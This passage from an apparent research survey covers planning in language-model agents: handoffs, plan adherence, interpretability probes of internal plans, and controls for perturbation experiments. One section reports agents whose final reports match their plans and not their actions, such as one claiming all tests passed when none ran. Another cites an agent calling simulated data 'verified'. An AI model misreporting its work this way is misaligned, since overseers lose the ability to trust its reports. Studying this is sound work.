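This contribution can come from information other than a plan. Suppose a new agent takes over the twelve-step report at B3. It can see the chart and a folder of half-translated reviews, but not that one translation service has already failed twice or that the first agent has promised a colleague the report by noon. Knowing these facts would help the new agent.

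The contribution of a record is also a net effect, since the record may contain both a useful plan and old mistakes that mislead the agent, and these could cancel out. In *ContinuityBench*, the summary alone did better than the summary with the full history in 11 of 18 combinations of benchmark, model and type of interruption. If the two were equally good, the summary alone would do at least this well by chance about 24% of the time. The result is weak evidence that summaries are better, but it gives no sign that a longer record reliably helps. In some of the failures, the agent relied too heavily on the extra context.

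In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) show more clearly what the record contributes. They stopped a Qwen agent at 181 points during software repairs, froze the code and had three models continue from each point. The table shows how often the new agent finished with a correct fix and the median number of events it needed, counting its actions and their results.

| New agent | Record received | Correct fix | Events |
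|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | None | 46.4% | 99 |
| Qwen | Structured notes | 50.8% | 55 |
| Qwen | Full record | 52.5% | 41 |
| Gemma | None | 42.5% | 49 |
| Gemma | Structured notes | 43.6% | 39 |
| Gemma | Full record | 49.2% | 21 |
| Devstral | None | 34.3% | 175 |
| Devstral | Structured notes | 44.8% | 125 |
| Devstral | Full record | 49.2% | 73 |

The record reduced work much more consistently than it improved success. In 61 of the 181 cases, the code was already correct when the new agent took over, so the new agent only had to avoid breaking it. Agents without a record needed the most events when the first agent had seen a test fail and had begun to respond. The files contained the changed code, but not which test had failed or why the first agent had made the change. Much of the record's value therefore seems to have come from its evidence about past attempts.

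A record can also stop an agent from repeating an action. In some tasks in *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (Li, Maeda and colleagues, 2026), an earlier agent had already changed an order's delivery address, and the new agent had to recognise this and not change it again. Across 739 invented tasks, GPT-5.4 met every requirement 44.7% of the time when given only the latest part of the transcript, 52.1% when given an equally long list of facts, commitments and completed actions, and 57.9% when given the full history.

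All six models that Li and colleagues tested did best with the full history, unlike in *ContinuityBench*. Their tasks mostly check whether the agent keeps track of facts and finished work, so a complete record is especially useful. Irrelevant or misleading history may be more harmful when an agent has to finish a long job.

To isolate the plan's effect, an experimenter could give new agents the same facts but different plans, each for an equally good route. If their choices varied with the plan they received, the other information in the record couldn't explain the difference.

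### Do agents follow the plans they declare?

*Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* compares agents' plans with their actions on household, web and software tasks. Three models each wrote a plan, which stayed in the context while the agent worked one step at a time. A program then checked whether the agent had carried out every planned step in order, allowing extra actions in between.

Agents kept to their plans in 12 to 45% of runs on three of the four benchmarks, depending on the model, and in 42 to 68% on the web benchmark WebArena. The paper's summary gives the first range as 22 to 45%, but its detailed results put Gemma at 12% on software repairs. All these figures are rough, because two people who judged 100 of the household runs often disagreed, and the program agreed with them only about as well as they agreed with each other.

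Agents kept to longer plans less often, partly because every extra step is another chance to go wrong, as in the horizon formula. DeepSeek-V4 kept to 37% of its household plans with four or five steps. If its chance of departing from the plan were the same at every step, it would keep to about 23% of plans with six or seven steps, close to the 21% observed. Qwen and Gemma kept to only 10% and 5% of plans with six or seven steps, well below what their results on shorter plans would predict, so longer plans must have caused them some further difficulty.

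Having a plan in the context made little difference to DeepSeek's success rate, which went from 44% to 48% on household tasks and from 38% to 36% on software repairs. When the harness divided the task into subgoals and gave each one to a separate worker, the rate rose to 84% on household tasks and 44% on software repairs. Another method reached 92% on household tasks, but it tried several plans and chose the best attempt.

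The harness now controlled the order of work, so these gains don't show that the model had become better at keeping to a plan. Completing more of a plan didn't guarantee success either. DeepSeek completed 81% of the steps in its plans with subgoals and solved 84% of the household tasks. With a simpler method that revised the plan after each step, it completed every step but solved only 63%. A language model's ratings of plan quality also correlated only weakly with success (at most 0.18).

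### Reports that drift back to the plan

An agent's final report is an unreliable guide to whether it followed its plan. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared plans, tool calls and final reports from real sessions in which developers used coding agents. They reduced all three to sequences of six types of action, such as reading files, writing files and running commands. For the 2,646 sessions with a usable plan, they calculated

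divergence = 1 − (planned steps found in the log in the planned order) / (all planned steps)

The average divergence was 0.36, and agents never carried out 27.7% of their stated steps. Comparing broad action types may miss further departures, because an agent that planned to edit one file but edited another would still count as following its plan. Divergence didn't predict whether a developer later changed the agent's code, so departing from the plan wasn't generally a sign of poor work.

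Agents also wrote plans at different levels of detail. An early task list usually followed the user's request, while later plans in prose described the next few changes to the code. The two agreed only weakly in sessions with both. This fits Bratman's view that plans start out partial.

For 2,327 sessions, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also measured whether the report was closer to the plan or to what the agent did:

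drift = share of the report found in the plan − share found in the log

Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests, but skips the tests and still reports all three actions. All of its report matches the plan, but only two-thirds matches the log, so the drift is 1/3. In one real session, the agent reported that all tests had passed, but the log contained only searches through the test files.

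The median drift was zero, so reports didn't generally favour the plan. But drift tended to rise as agents diverged from their plans (correlation 0.55). Reports tended to match agents' actions more closely when agents followed their plans, and to match the plans when agents abandoned them.

Some of this relationship may come from how the measures are calculated, because both use the same log. If no tests ran, a plan that mentions testing raises divergence and a report that mentions testing raises drift, even if the agent ignored the plan while writing the report. Adjusting for the lengths of the plan, log and report barely changed the relationship. Comparing each report with plans from unrelated sessions would be a stronger check.

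### Revised plans that look worse but work better

Agents can also abandon a plan because they have learned something that makes another one better. Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026) studied this in *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, using 104 tasks on live websites. An agent that repeatedly failed to reach a subgoal could continue from its last success with adjusted steps or discard the plan and write a new one. Each agent could revise its plan once.

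The researchers compared plans written by GPT-5 nano with plans based on experts' notes. The model wrote some plans in ordinary language and others in PDDL, a formal language for specifying what each action requires and changes.

| Measure | Ordinary language, before | After | PDDL, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human steps matched exactly | 60.6% | 56.1% | 67.7% | 59.0% |
| Human steps missing | 4.2% | 4.0% | 2.2% | 14.5% |
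| Model's steps with no human counterpart | 29.4% | 35.0% | 15.4% | 15.4% |

The revised plans were less like the human ones, but agents completed more of the subgoals in them and more tasks overall. By then the agent had explored the website and could choose steps that worked there. Some of the apparent decline in the PDDL plans may also be harmless, since a plan for the remaining work doesn't need to include steps the agent has already finished.

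Better plans would solve only part of the problem. Even with the human plans, the agent completed only 36.4% of tasks. It often failed because it repeated actions that had no effect or followed links that didn't exist. Some of the improvement after replanning may have come from having another attempt. The main results combine adjusted plans with new ones, so they don't show which kind of revision helped more.

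## Can a plan be found and changed inside the network?

Researchers have found plans inside some neural networks and changed the networks' behaviour by rewriting those plans. The clearest cases are a game-playing network that plans routes for boxes and language models that select a rhyming word before writing the line that ends with it. The evidence for language-model agents is weaker. Probes have recovered rough sequences of upcoming moves from one model, but nobody has rewritten such a sequence and seen the agent carry out the new one. All of these tasks are also far shorter than the work agents now do.

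### Reading a plan and rewriting it

As a network runs, each of its layers computes a list of numbers called activations. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts some property from them. An experimenter could build one for the agent writing the twelve-step report by recording the activations at B2 in many runs, labeling each run by whether the agent went on to translate or classify the reviews first, and training the classifier to predict the label. If the probe predicts well on new runs, the activations at B2 contain information about what the agent will do later.

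An intervention changes the activations while the network is running. The experimenter might add the numbers that the probe associates with classifying first, or use patching, which copies in activations from a run where the agent classified first. If the agent then classifies first, the altered activations can affect the order of its work.

Reading a plan out of a network is weaker evidence that the network uses it than changing the plan is, because a network may contain information that it doesn't use. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict its outputs far in advance, but the model doesn't need to plan to produce them. A probe can also do some of the planning itself. For example, if the activations describe a maze, a powerful enough probe could find the way through it.

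Interventions can also mislead, because a large change will disrupt almost any network. Experimenters therefore need to compare it with random changes of the same size and check that the behaviour changes in a way that matches the intervention. Hanna and Ameisen require two effects before they call something planning in a language model. An internal representation must cause the model to produce a particular word or idea later (forward planning). It must also shape the words in between so that the later one fits (backward planning), which is a small-scale version of anticipation.

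### A network that plans in Sokoban

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for plans in a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an eight-by-eight grid. Some pushes can't be undone, so an early mistake can make the puzzle impossible to solve. The network learned by trial and error over 250 million moves, without a built-in planning algorithm or model of the game. It keeps a memory from one move to the next and performs three rounds of computation, called ticks, before each move.

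The researchers guessed that the network would plan square by square. For each square, they asked from which direction the agent would next step onto it, and in which direction the agent would next push a box off it. Each question has five possible answers: up, down, left, right and never. The answers depend on how the agent plays the rest of the game, so the researchers could fill them in only after the game ended.

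Each layer of the network's memory holds 32 numbers per square. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight for each possible answer and adds up the results. Each probe needed only 160 weights, too few to compute much by itself. The researchers trained the probes on 3,000 games and tested them on 1,000 others. As a control, they trained similar probes on the board. The probes trained on the network's memory did far better, so the network must have computed something about its future moves that a simple probe couldn't get from the board.

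The decoded answers usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets when drawn on the board. In some examples the network extended a route forward from a box, in others backward from a target, and it could work on several routes at once. In one case it began with an obvious short route, dropped that route when it proved impossible, and formed a longer one. The researchers took this as a sign that the network evaluates its plans, though the evidence here consists of examples rather than a measurement of how often this happens.

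They also measured how plans develop by making the agent stand still for the first five moves of 1,000 games, which gave it 15 extra ticks. The decoded plans matched the agent's later behaviour increasingly well over those ticks, which is consistent with the network using the time to improve its plan.

To test whether the plans controlled behaviour, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. Without intervention, the agent took the short route. They then added the probe's numbers for "never" to the squares on the short route, and its numbers for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. They counted a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. In half the levels the routes were for the agent itself, and in the other half they were for a box. As a control, they added numbers from untrained probes, scaled to a similar size.

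| Layer edited | Agent's path: trained probe | Agent's path: control | Box's path: trained probe | Box's path: control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The results for the third layer are strong, especially for boxes, where the control almost never worked. The results for the agent's path are less convincing because the controls succeeded about 30% of the time. Their success rates also varied widely between sets of random numbers, with standard deviations of 33 to 38 percentage points. Almost any disturbance to the short route may sometimes be enough to drive the agent off it. The 200 levels of each type are 25 designs, each in eight rotated or reflected versions, so they provide less independent evidence than 200 separate designs would.

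Evidence from training supports the conclusion. The researchers saved a copy of the network after every million moves for the first 50 million. Copies whose plans were easier to decode also tended to solve more additional levels when given extra thinking time. The network seems to have learned to form plans and to use extra thinking time together.

This is good evidence that the network plans, but it doesn't show whether the network keeps a plan from one move to the next. Its memory would let it do so, but the researchers repeated the "never" edit before every move, so the experiment doesn't show that a changed plan would have lasted by itself. The whole board was also visible throughout, so a network that worked out its route again before each move could have played just as well.

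### Choosing the rhyme before the line

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found a plan inside Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They gave the model the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". To find out whether the model had planned the rhyme or had improvised the line and looked for a rhyme only at the last word, the researchers trained a second network to re-express the model's activations as 30 million features, many of which respond to a single recognisable idea.

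Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features there, the model ended the line with "habit" instead and wrote different words before it to suit that ending. The "rabbit" features had helped produce the word "like", which sets up the comparison with a rabbit.

In this poem, the researchers suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" and added a feature for "green" at one position at a time. Only the change at the line break affected the last word. They then added "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and the line ended with the added word 70% of the time. In one published example, the model followed a line ending in "fall" with "And all the world is wet and green", which ends with the added word but doesn't rhyme.

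These results show that the model can plan a line, but they don't show that it always does. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the others, their method may have missed the features, or the model may not have planned. They also say that their method gives a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that they chose to present the successes.

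### Do other models plan their rhymes?

The finding extends to some other models, but the plan isn't always in the same place. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) tested 23 open models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters in *What's the plan?* They averaged a model's activations over lines ending in a target rhyme, subtracted the average for another rhyme, and added the difference at a single position in a new poem. Adding it at the last word of the first line steered every model towards the target rhyme, although it worked poorly in some of the models that were worst at rhyming.

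The rest of the line changed to fit the new rhyme. After a first line ending in "wing", one model wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards words that rhyme with "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". To test whether the middle of a line led towards its rhyme, the researchers removed the first line and the final word of the second, then had models complete the second line. The models chose a word with the intended rhyme more often than chance, and about as often for steered lines as for unsteered ones.

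Changing the last word's activations is a little like changing the word itself, though, so an effect there shows that the model uses that word to choose a rhyme, but not that it has stored a separate plan. Steering at the line break, where Claude 3.5 Haiku held its plan, had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B.

*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) provides the clearest case of a probe reading information that the model doesn't use. In the largest Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models tested, probes could predict the coming rhyme from activations at the line break. Replacing those activations with ones from a poem with a different rhyme produced the new rhyme in up to 63% of lines in Gemma-3-27B. The same change had almost no effect at any layer in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, although patching at the last word of the first line worked well.

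In Gemma-3-27B, the researchers could follow the plan from the last word to the line break. Patching the last word worked in the early layers and stopped working at about layer 30, just as patching the line break began to work. Most of the transfer passed through five attention heads, the parts of a language model that copy information between positions. Changing only what these five heads carried from the last word to the line break produced the new rhyme in 57% of lines. The main estimates come from five pairs of poems with 20 lines each, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the difference between the models is large.

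In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) tested smaller models and found no usable plan at the line break. In the most direct test, Jacopin took two poems that were identical except for the last word of the third line and copied all of one poem's line-break activations into the other. Gemma 2 2B switched to the new rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the copying, a difference that could be due to chance.

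Another of Jacopin's tests shows how an intervention can appear to work for the wrong reason. Adding a word's feature at the line break made Gemma 2 2B begin the next line with that word in 703 of 720 cases, but did not produce the matching rhyme at the end. The intervention had changed the next word rather than a plan for the line. Jacopin concludes that the original result may not apply to models this small, not that it was wrong.

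Hanna and Ameisen found a different mechanism in Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. These models usually start the second line with little planning, then retrieve the rhyme from the first line near the end. Steering the larger models changed the rhyme in about 40% of couplets, but the words the steered models wrote before it made the new rhyme no more likely than the original words did. This seems to conflict with the result from Maar and colleagues, whose models included Qwen3. However, Hanna and Ameisen left the first line in place, where the model could still find a rhyme. Maar and colleagues removed it, which probably makes a weak influence on the words before the rhyme easier to detect.

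Qwen-3 did plan over shorter distances. A model completing "Someone who handles financial records is" has to choose "a" or "an" before it writes "accountant". The 14-billion-parameter model usually chose correctly, and it did worse when the researchers switched off its features for the coming noun. Boosting the corresponding features helped smaller models that had chosen wrongly, while boosting random features didn't.

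These mechanisms differ much as a maintained plan differs from a recomputed one. A model that looks back at the first line when it needs a rhyme is working from the record. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemma-3-27B form a representation at the line break and use it several words later. This meets the definition of a maintained plan, with words as the steps, although the plan lasts for only one line of verse.

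### Plans in a language-model agent

In their maze study, Arghal and colleagues probed an agent that acts in an environment. Their plan decoder used GPT-OSS-20B's activations at three tokens, either just before the model began to reason about its first move or just after it finished, to predict the next ten moves. It predicted all ten at once, so it couldn't base later predictions on earlier ones.

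Before reasoning, the best decoder got the first move right 41.5% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. After reasoning, it got 66.5%. For sequences of five moves or more, the activations from before reasoning were more informative. The decoder got the first five moves all correct in 7.3% of cases, compared with about 0.1% for random guessing, and the first seven in 3.8%, compared with about 0.006%.

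Random guessing is a weak baseline because routes through a maze aren't random. A decoder with only a rough idea of the goal's direction could beat it by predicting several moves that way. The activations contained this information, since other probes located the agent and the goal to within two squares on average. Arghal and colleagues point out that larger decoders didn't do consistently better, which suggests that the decoder wasn't solving the maze itself. But even a small decoder could learn to predict moves toward the goal. A decoder trained on the maze alone, like the control in the Sokoban study, would be a better comparison.

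The researchers moved the agent or the goal to create a second maze that required a different move, then patched activations from one maze into the other. Patching a single layer changed the agent's move in 0 of 456 runs, while patching all the layers together always changed it. When both mazes required the same move, patching left the move unchanged in all 144 runs, so the procedure wasn't disrupting the model. These interventions didn't test the decoded plan.

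Arghal and colleagues suggest that the relevant information is spread across layers. That is plausible, but the success with all layers provides little evidence about planning. Replacing the activations at every layer worked only at the tokens that describe the maze or at the token just before the answer. The first is almost the same as showing the model a different maze, and the second is close to replacing the answer, so neither isolates a plan for later moves.

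### The belief-action gap

*The belief-action gap in language model agents* used the same model in a maze with a key and a locked door, over 3,194 decisions. It asks whether an agent makes bad moves because it has the wrong information or because it doesn't act on the information it has. The researchers used probes to estimate how likely the model thought each possible position was, and inferred from its choices how much it valued each position. The belief-action gap is then

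gap = expected value of the best move − expected value of the chosen move

where both expectations use the model's estimated beliefs, even if they are wrong. Suppose an agent gives an 80% chance to being in a place where going up is worth 1 and going right is worth 0, and a 20% chance to being in a place where the values are reversed. Going up has an expected value of 0.8 and going right 0.2. If the agent goes right, the gap is 0.6.

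The average gap fell from 0.467 before reasoning to 0.268 after it, even though the agent's position became harder to decode. A probe placed the agent within one square of its true position 95.5% of the time before reasoning and 60.8% afterwards. The agent's moves therefore seem to have become more consistent with its beliefs without those beliefs becoming more precise. In three cases, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked a direction but still chose that direction.

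The size of the gap is uncertain because the estimated values predicted the agent's moves poorly. They correctly predicted 29.2% of moves before reasoning, barely better than guessing among four directions, and 45.2% after. The researchers also fitted the two sets of values separately, so the two gaps may not be on the same scale.

Editing the model's activations had little effect on its moves and was far less effective than editing its written reasoning. A probe could read how decided the model was from the last few tokens of its reasoning. Adding a direction associated with a particular move at those tokens produced that move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as a random direction. Replacing all the activations at those tokens with those from another decision produced the other decision's move in 20.8% of cases at the best layer.

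This is only limited evidence against an internal plan. The probe measured how decided the model was, while the edits were meant to change its decision, and the two may depend on different activations. The agent also received no record of its earlier moves, so it could not keep a plan from one move to the next. Within a single decision, though, the results suggest that a reasoning model's choice depends heavily on what it has written, so a search for its plan should include that text.

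### Adding probes to mid-task perturbations

The second line of a couplet takes about eight tokens and the maze decoder covered ten moves, whereas many of the tasks that METR sets agents take skilled people hours. Longer tasks also make probes harder to build. Every square in Sokoban has the same five possible answers, but the next step in office work could be almost anything, so the experimenter must choose in advance which decision to look for. Only developers can examine the activations of the strongest closed models.

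The puzzles also removed most of the need for memory. Arghal and colleagues tried harder mazes in which squares stayed hidden until the agent came close, and gave the agent a record of its earlier moves. Both GPT-OSS-20B and the much stronger GPT-5.1 backtracked needlessly and walked towards known dead ends. The models' reasoning focused on the next step and seldom mentioned earlier ones. The researchers set these mazes aside because they couldn't tell whether the agents lacked ability or direction. The published probes therefore come from mazes where keeping a plan would have made little difference.

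The Sokoban study comes closest to a combined experiment. Bush and colleagues give examples of levels where walls appear or disappear, and use their probes to follow the network's plan as it adapts. They didn't measure how often or how quickly it adapts.

With a language-model agent, a probe could show when the plan changes. Suppose the user says at A2 that the report must be in French. The experimenter could train a probe to predict which language the agent will translate the reviews into at B3, then read it after every action. If the prediction switched to French while the agent was still working on the sales figures, the agent had probably already changed its plan for B3. If it switched only at B3, the agent probably didn't work out that the translations should be in French until then. The translations would be identical in both cases. The control in which only the accompanying email must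 be in French would show whether the probe was just responding to the word "French".

Probes could also help explain failures. An agent that translates the reviews into English may never have changed its plan, or may have changed it and then lost the change. The probe's readings would differ between these two cases, even though the agent's actions would look the same.

Showing that a plan persists would require intervening on the activations. In the commitment test, where the agent can translate and classify the reviews in either order, the experimenter could edit the activations once, before the outage, to encode the opposite order. If the agent followed the new order after the outage, and a random edit of the same size had no such effect, the edited representation would have influenced a later step.

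The usual agent loop makes this difficult because the edit disappears if the server recomputes the activations from the text. The experimenter would have to keep the edited values in the cache and exclude runs in which the agent mentioned the new order in its reasoning, since it could have followed that text instead of the edit.

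## What else could explain a recovery or a failure?

An agent can fail after a perturbation for reasons unrelated to planning, such as missing the fault or losing track of its files. It can also recover without a plan, because the harness may have retried the broken call or training may have taught the agent a routine for dealing with errors. Small models that learned such a routine from artificial errors were far worse at recognising natural ones. The table lists the main rival explanations and a control that tests each.

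| Rival explanation | Control | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent didn't notice the fault | Announce the fault | It recovers once told |
| It lost track of its work | Ask it to describe the current state | Its description is wrong before its actions are |
| The extra text did the damage | Add neutral text of the same length | Neutral text does as much damage |
| The inserted text was unlike the model's own | Replay the model's own errors | The recovery rate changes |
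| The harness supplied the retry or the plan | Keep the harness fixed, or remove that part | The recovery disappears with the part |
| The rest of the task became harder | Start a fresh agent from the same state | The fresh agent does as badly |
| Training taught a routine for errors | Use disturbances unlike those in training | The agent recovers only from familiar kinds |

### Did the agent notice, and did it know where it was?

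Agents can miss their own silent mistakes as well as silent tool failures. In *CRITICTOOL* (2025), a benchmark of mistakes in tool calls, an agent could pick the wrong tool but give it valid inputs, so nothing visibly failed. Models often ignored the mistake or changed the call without identifying the problem. They did better when a mistake produced an error message.

Telling an agent about a fault rules out this explanation, but the agent may still fail to recover, as Panthi and Abdelfattah also found with their notices. In *CCTU* (2026), agents had to use tools under complex restrictions and received detailed feedback whenever they broke one. Claude Opus 4.6 corrected 65.36% of its violations, the highest rate of any model tested, while OpenAI's o3 corrected only 18.57%.

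Agents can also acknowledge evidence of an error and carry on unchanged, as happened in 19 of the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied. One agent noted that some distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms it was checking as verified.

As a control, experimenters should also announce a fault in some runs where nothing is wrong, because some weaker models in *CRITICTOOL* treated correct steps as errors. These runs help distinguish agents that check and find no fault from agents that simply obey the notice and may undo correct work.

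An agent can also apply a sound plan to a situation that no longer exists. If the agent preparing the twelve-step report treats the translation as finished when it isn't, its next planned step, classifying the reviews, will fail. In *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition*, Song and Cai (2026) tested how often failures begin this way. They built three simulated tasks that involved moving objects between containers, finding a way through locked doors, and chaining tool calls.

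Song and Cai had the model update a structured description of the current state after each action, and compared it with the simulator's record. They noted when agreement, averaged over recent steps, first fell below half, and when the agent first attempted an impossible action. In runs that collapsed near the limit of what the agents could handle, the drop in agreement came first in 71 to 78% of cases. The impossible action came first in at most 3%, and both occurred at the same step in the rest. The median lead was two steps.

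The agent's design partly explains this order. The agent chose its actions by reading the description, so a bad description would usually lead to a bad action. The figures also cover only failed runs, so they don't show how often an agent with a poor description still succeeded.

Success dropped suddenly as agents had more to track. On the object-moving task, Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded every time at a state size of 5 (the total number of rooms, containers and items). It never succeeded at 20 or above, and tests at finer intervals put the drop at about 14. A perturbation that gives an agent more to track, such as an outage that leaves behind a few half-finished files, might push it past such a limit without affecting its ability to plan.

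Asking an agent to describe its state may help it, because the answer becomes part of its record. The experimenter can avoid this by copying the run and asking only in the copy while the original continues. If the description is correct but the next action makes no sense, the agent probably did not fail because it lost track of the state.

### Extra text and unfamiliar text

Perturbations usually add text, so experiments need both a length-matched control like IntentFlux's and runs with no added text. The first comparison isolates the effect of the message's content, and the second measures the overall effect of sending it. After correction for multiple comparisons, one measure of behaviour in *When Agents Commit Too Soon* differed significantly between the commitment instruction and the matched filler, but not between the instruction and no added text.

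Inserted text may also do damage because the model would never have written it. *SCOPE* (2026) had a 7-billion-parameter model continue a smaller model's wrong solutions to maths problems, and sorted the solutions by perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a text is according to a model. The larger model recovered more often from the solutions with the lowest perplexity than from those with the highest, by a margin of up to 19.4%. But the high-perplexity solutions may also have contained worse reasoning, so the result doesn't show that unfamiliarity alone caused the difference.

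Using a model's own errors avoids the problem of unfamiliar text, but models make more errors on tasks they find hard, so a low recovery rate could reflect the difficulty of the tasks. The experimenter can check this by restarting each run from just before the mistake and from just after it. If the agent usually fails from the earlier point too, the mistake isn't the main cause of failure.

*PivotOPD* (2026) compares several models fairly by starting them all from the same mistakes. It took 72 mistakes from runs in the simulated household ALFWorld, restored the environment to the moment after each one, and checked that it matched the recording. Each model then continued eight times from every mistake, for 576 attempts per model. No model could look better because it had made easier mistakes. But a shared mistake can't be every model's own, so this method gives up some of the benefit of using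 natural errors.

*ParaRecover* (2026) combines real errors with 14 kinds of injected ones. Comparing recovery on the two sets could show whether injected errors are a good substitute for real ones, if the tasks are equally difficult.

### What did the harness do?

An agent can get credit or blame for something its harness did. Wang and colleagues found an example in Magentic-One, a team of agents with a coordinator. In 26 of 58 failed runs, the model provider's content filter blocked a request from the coordinator and ended the run. In 25 of these, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had written. The benchmark labels 21 of those 25 failures as the fault of an agent other than the coordinator. An experimenter who counted these runs would be measuring the filter and the harness as well as the agents.

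A harness can also store the plan. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (Arjmandi, 2026) describes a system in which the model can only propose goals, hypotheses and actions. Ordinary code decides what to accept, compiles a plan and gives the model its next step. Arjmandi tested the system on ARC-AGI-3's interactive puzzles, with and without the stored plan.

Removing the stored plan raised the measured rate of plan abandonment from 0.00 to 1.00. To measure this without a stored plan, the code worked out the plan that the full system would have used but didn't show it to the model. "Abandonment" is therefore too strong a word for departing from a plan the model had never seen, and the result is better evidence that the harness was supplying the plan. It comes from one game, only two of the three runs without the plan could be scored, and the system completed no levels in any of its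 52 runs.

Arjmandi's checks on the experiment itself are more widely useful. The system rejects a run if, for example, more than a quarter of a component's proposals are invalid or the context exceeds a set length. These rules disqualified four of the first eight runs, and each case revealed a real defect. In another run, a bug assigned 96 clicks to the wrong objects, which made the agent appear to drift from its goal. Setting such rules in advance stops experimenters from deciding which runs to discard after seeing the results.

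The simplest control is to run every model in the same harness and switch off one feature at a time, such as automatic retries.

### Was the rest of the task harder?

A perturbation can leave an agent with more work or fewer ways to do it. *PivotOPD* accounted for this by calculating the fewest turns needed to finish from each mistake. For the mistakes each model recovered from, this minimum averaged 5.2 to 5.8 turns, depending on the model, so no model had recovered only from the easy ones.

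In open-ended work, nobody can usually calculate the shortest route. A fresh agent that starts from the same files gives a substitute. The experimenter needs one group of fresh agents that starts from the disturbed files and another that starts from undisturbed ones, because a fresh agent may do worse in any case without the earlier record. Let C be the success rate of agents that continue their own work and F the rate for fresh agents, with 0 for undisturbed files and 1 for disturbed ones. Then

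loss due to the agent's history = (C₀ − C₁) − (F₀ − F₁)

Suppose corrupting the sales file lowers success from 90% to 60% for continuing agents, a drop of 30 points, and from 80% to 55% for fresh ones, a drop of 25. Most of the continuing agents' drop therefore comes from the harder task, and only 5 points come from something in their history, such as a conclusion they had already drawn from the correct file. This subtraction is less reliable when the two groups' starting success rates differ widely, because an agent that starts at 20% can lose at most 20 points.

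### Could training explain the recovery?

A stepwise policy may have learned during training how to respond to errors, and developers train agents on errors followed by corrections. *Agentic-DPO* (2026) inserts a wrong tool call into a recording of an expert's work, adds a sentence in which the agent reconsiders, and trains the model to take the expert's next step. *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (2026) returns to a chosen point in an agent's failed run, gives the agent advice, and records a better continuation. An experimenter who inserts a wrong tool call may therefore be testing the agent on something it was trained to handle.

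Training on inserted errors doesn't necessarily teach a model to correct natural ones. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) tested this on three models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, using four-digit multiplication and four-by-four Sudoku puzzles. One version of each model trained only on correct solutions. For the other version, a fifth of the solutions contained one to four artificial errors, each with the sentence "Ah! I made a mistake" and the correct step. This version was trained to produce the sentence and the correction, but not the error.

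The researchers then gave the models trained on errors partial solutions that each stopped just after a mistake. Some mistakes were artificial, and others came from the version trained only on correct solutions. The table shows how often three of the models recognised each kind.

| Model and task | Artificial errors recognised | Natural errors recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, Sudoku | 94% | 8% |
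| Gemma 3, multiplication | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5, multiplication | 100% | 78% |

Recognising an error often didn't lead to a correction. On multiplication, Qwen2.5 corrected 99% of artificial errors but only 40% of natural ones. When a model's output flagged a mistake but didn't fix it, the model almost always repeated the original wrong step. Training on errors raised overall accuracy by less than 5 points on multiplication. On Sudoku, it raised accuracy by about 10 points for two of the models and not at all for Gemma.

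In multiplication, the program that generated the artificial errors could exactly reproduce 95 to 99% of a sample of natural errors, so the kind of error alone doesn't explain the gap between artificial and natural errors. Wu and colleagues conclude that the context matters. The program placed errors at random, while a model makes them where its own calculation goes wrong, and repeating that calculation may give the same wrong answer. The gap also appeared in Sudoku, where checking is easy, so difficulty in checking steps probably isn't the whole explanation. The researchers had considered that explanation for the surprisingly small gain on multiplication, where checking a step is about as hard as doing it.

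In a perturbation experiment, the trained Qwen2.5 would have appeared excellent at recognising Sudoku errors, even though it missed 92% of natural ones. Larger models may generalise better, but this result is a strong reason to include natural errors in any test of recovery.

Reinforcement learning can use the model's own errors instead. In *ReflectPO*, Li and Cai (2026) first measured how often Qwen3-8B, without special training, recovered from its errors on two benchmarks of multi-step tool use. GPT-5.6 Terra judged which steps were wrong and whether the agent later fixed them. About 84% of runs contained an error. The agent fixed 18.74% of its erroneous steps and fixed every error in 14.19% of the runs that contained any.

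ReflectPO trains the agent in four stages:

1. The agent attempts the same task eight times. A program looks for points where attempts diverged and led to different results, and for places where an attempt went round in a loop.
2. A stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, writes a hint about what to check or change.
3. The program restores the environment to the chosen point, and the agent continues with the hint.
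4. The training rewards the new actions according to how much better the result was. It removes the hint from the text, so that the agent learns to take those actions without it.

For a continuation that earns reward r′ where the original attempt earned r, the training signal is

A = (r′ − r) / σ, limited to the range from −1 to 1

Here σ measures how much the corresponding signals for ordinary actions vary across the batch. If the original attempt failed (r = 0), the continuation succeeded (r′ = 1) and σ is 0.5, the raw value is 2, which the method reduces to 1. A continuation that does no better than the original attempt gets a value of 0, even if it looks more careful.

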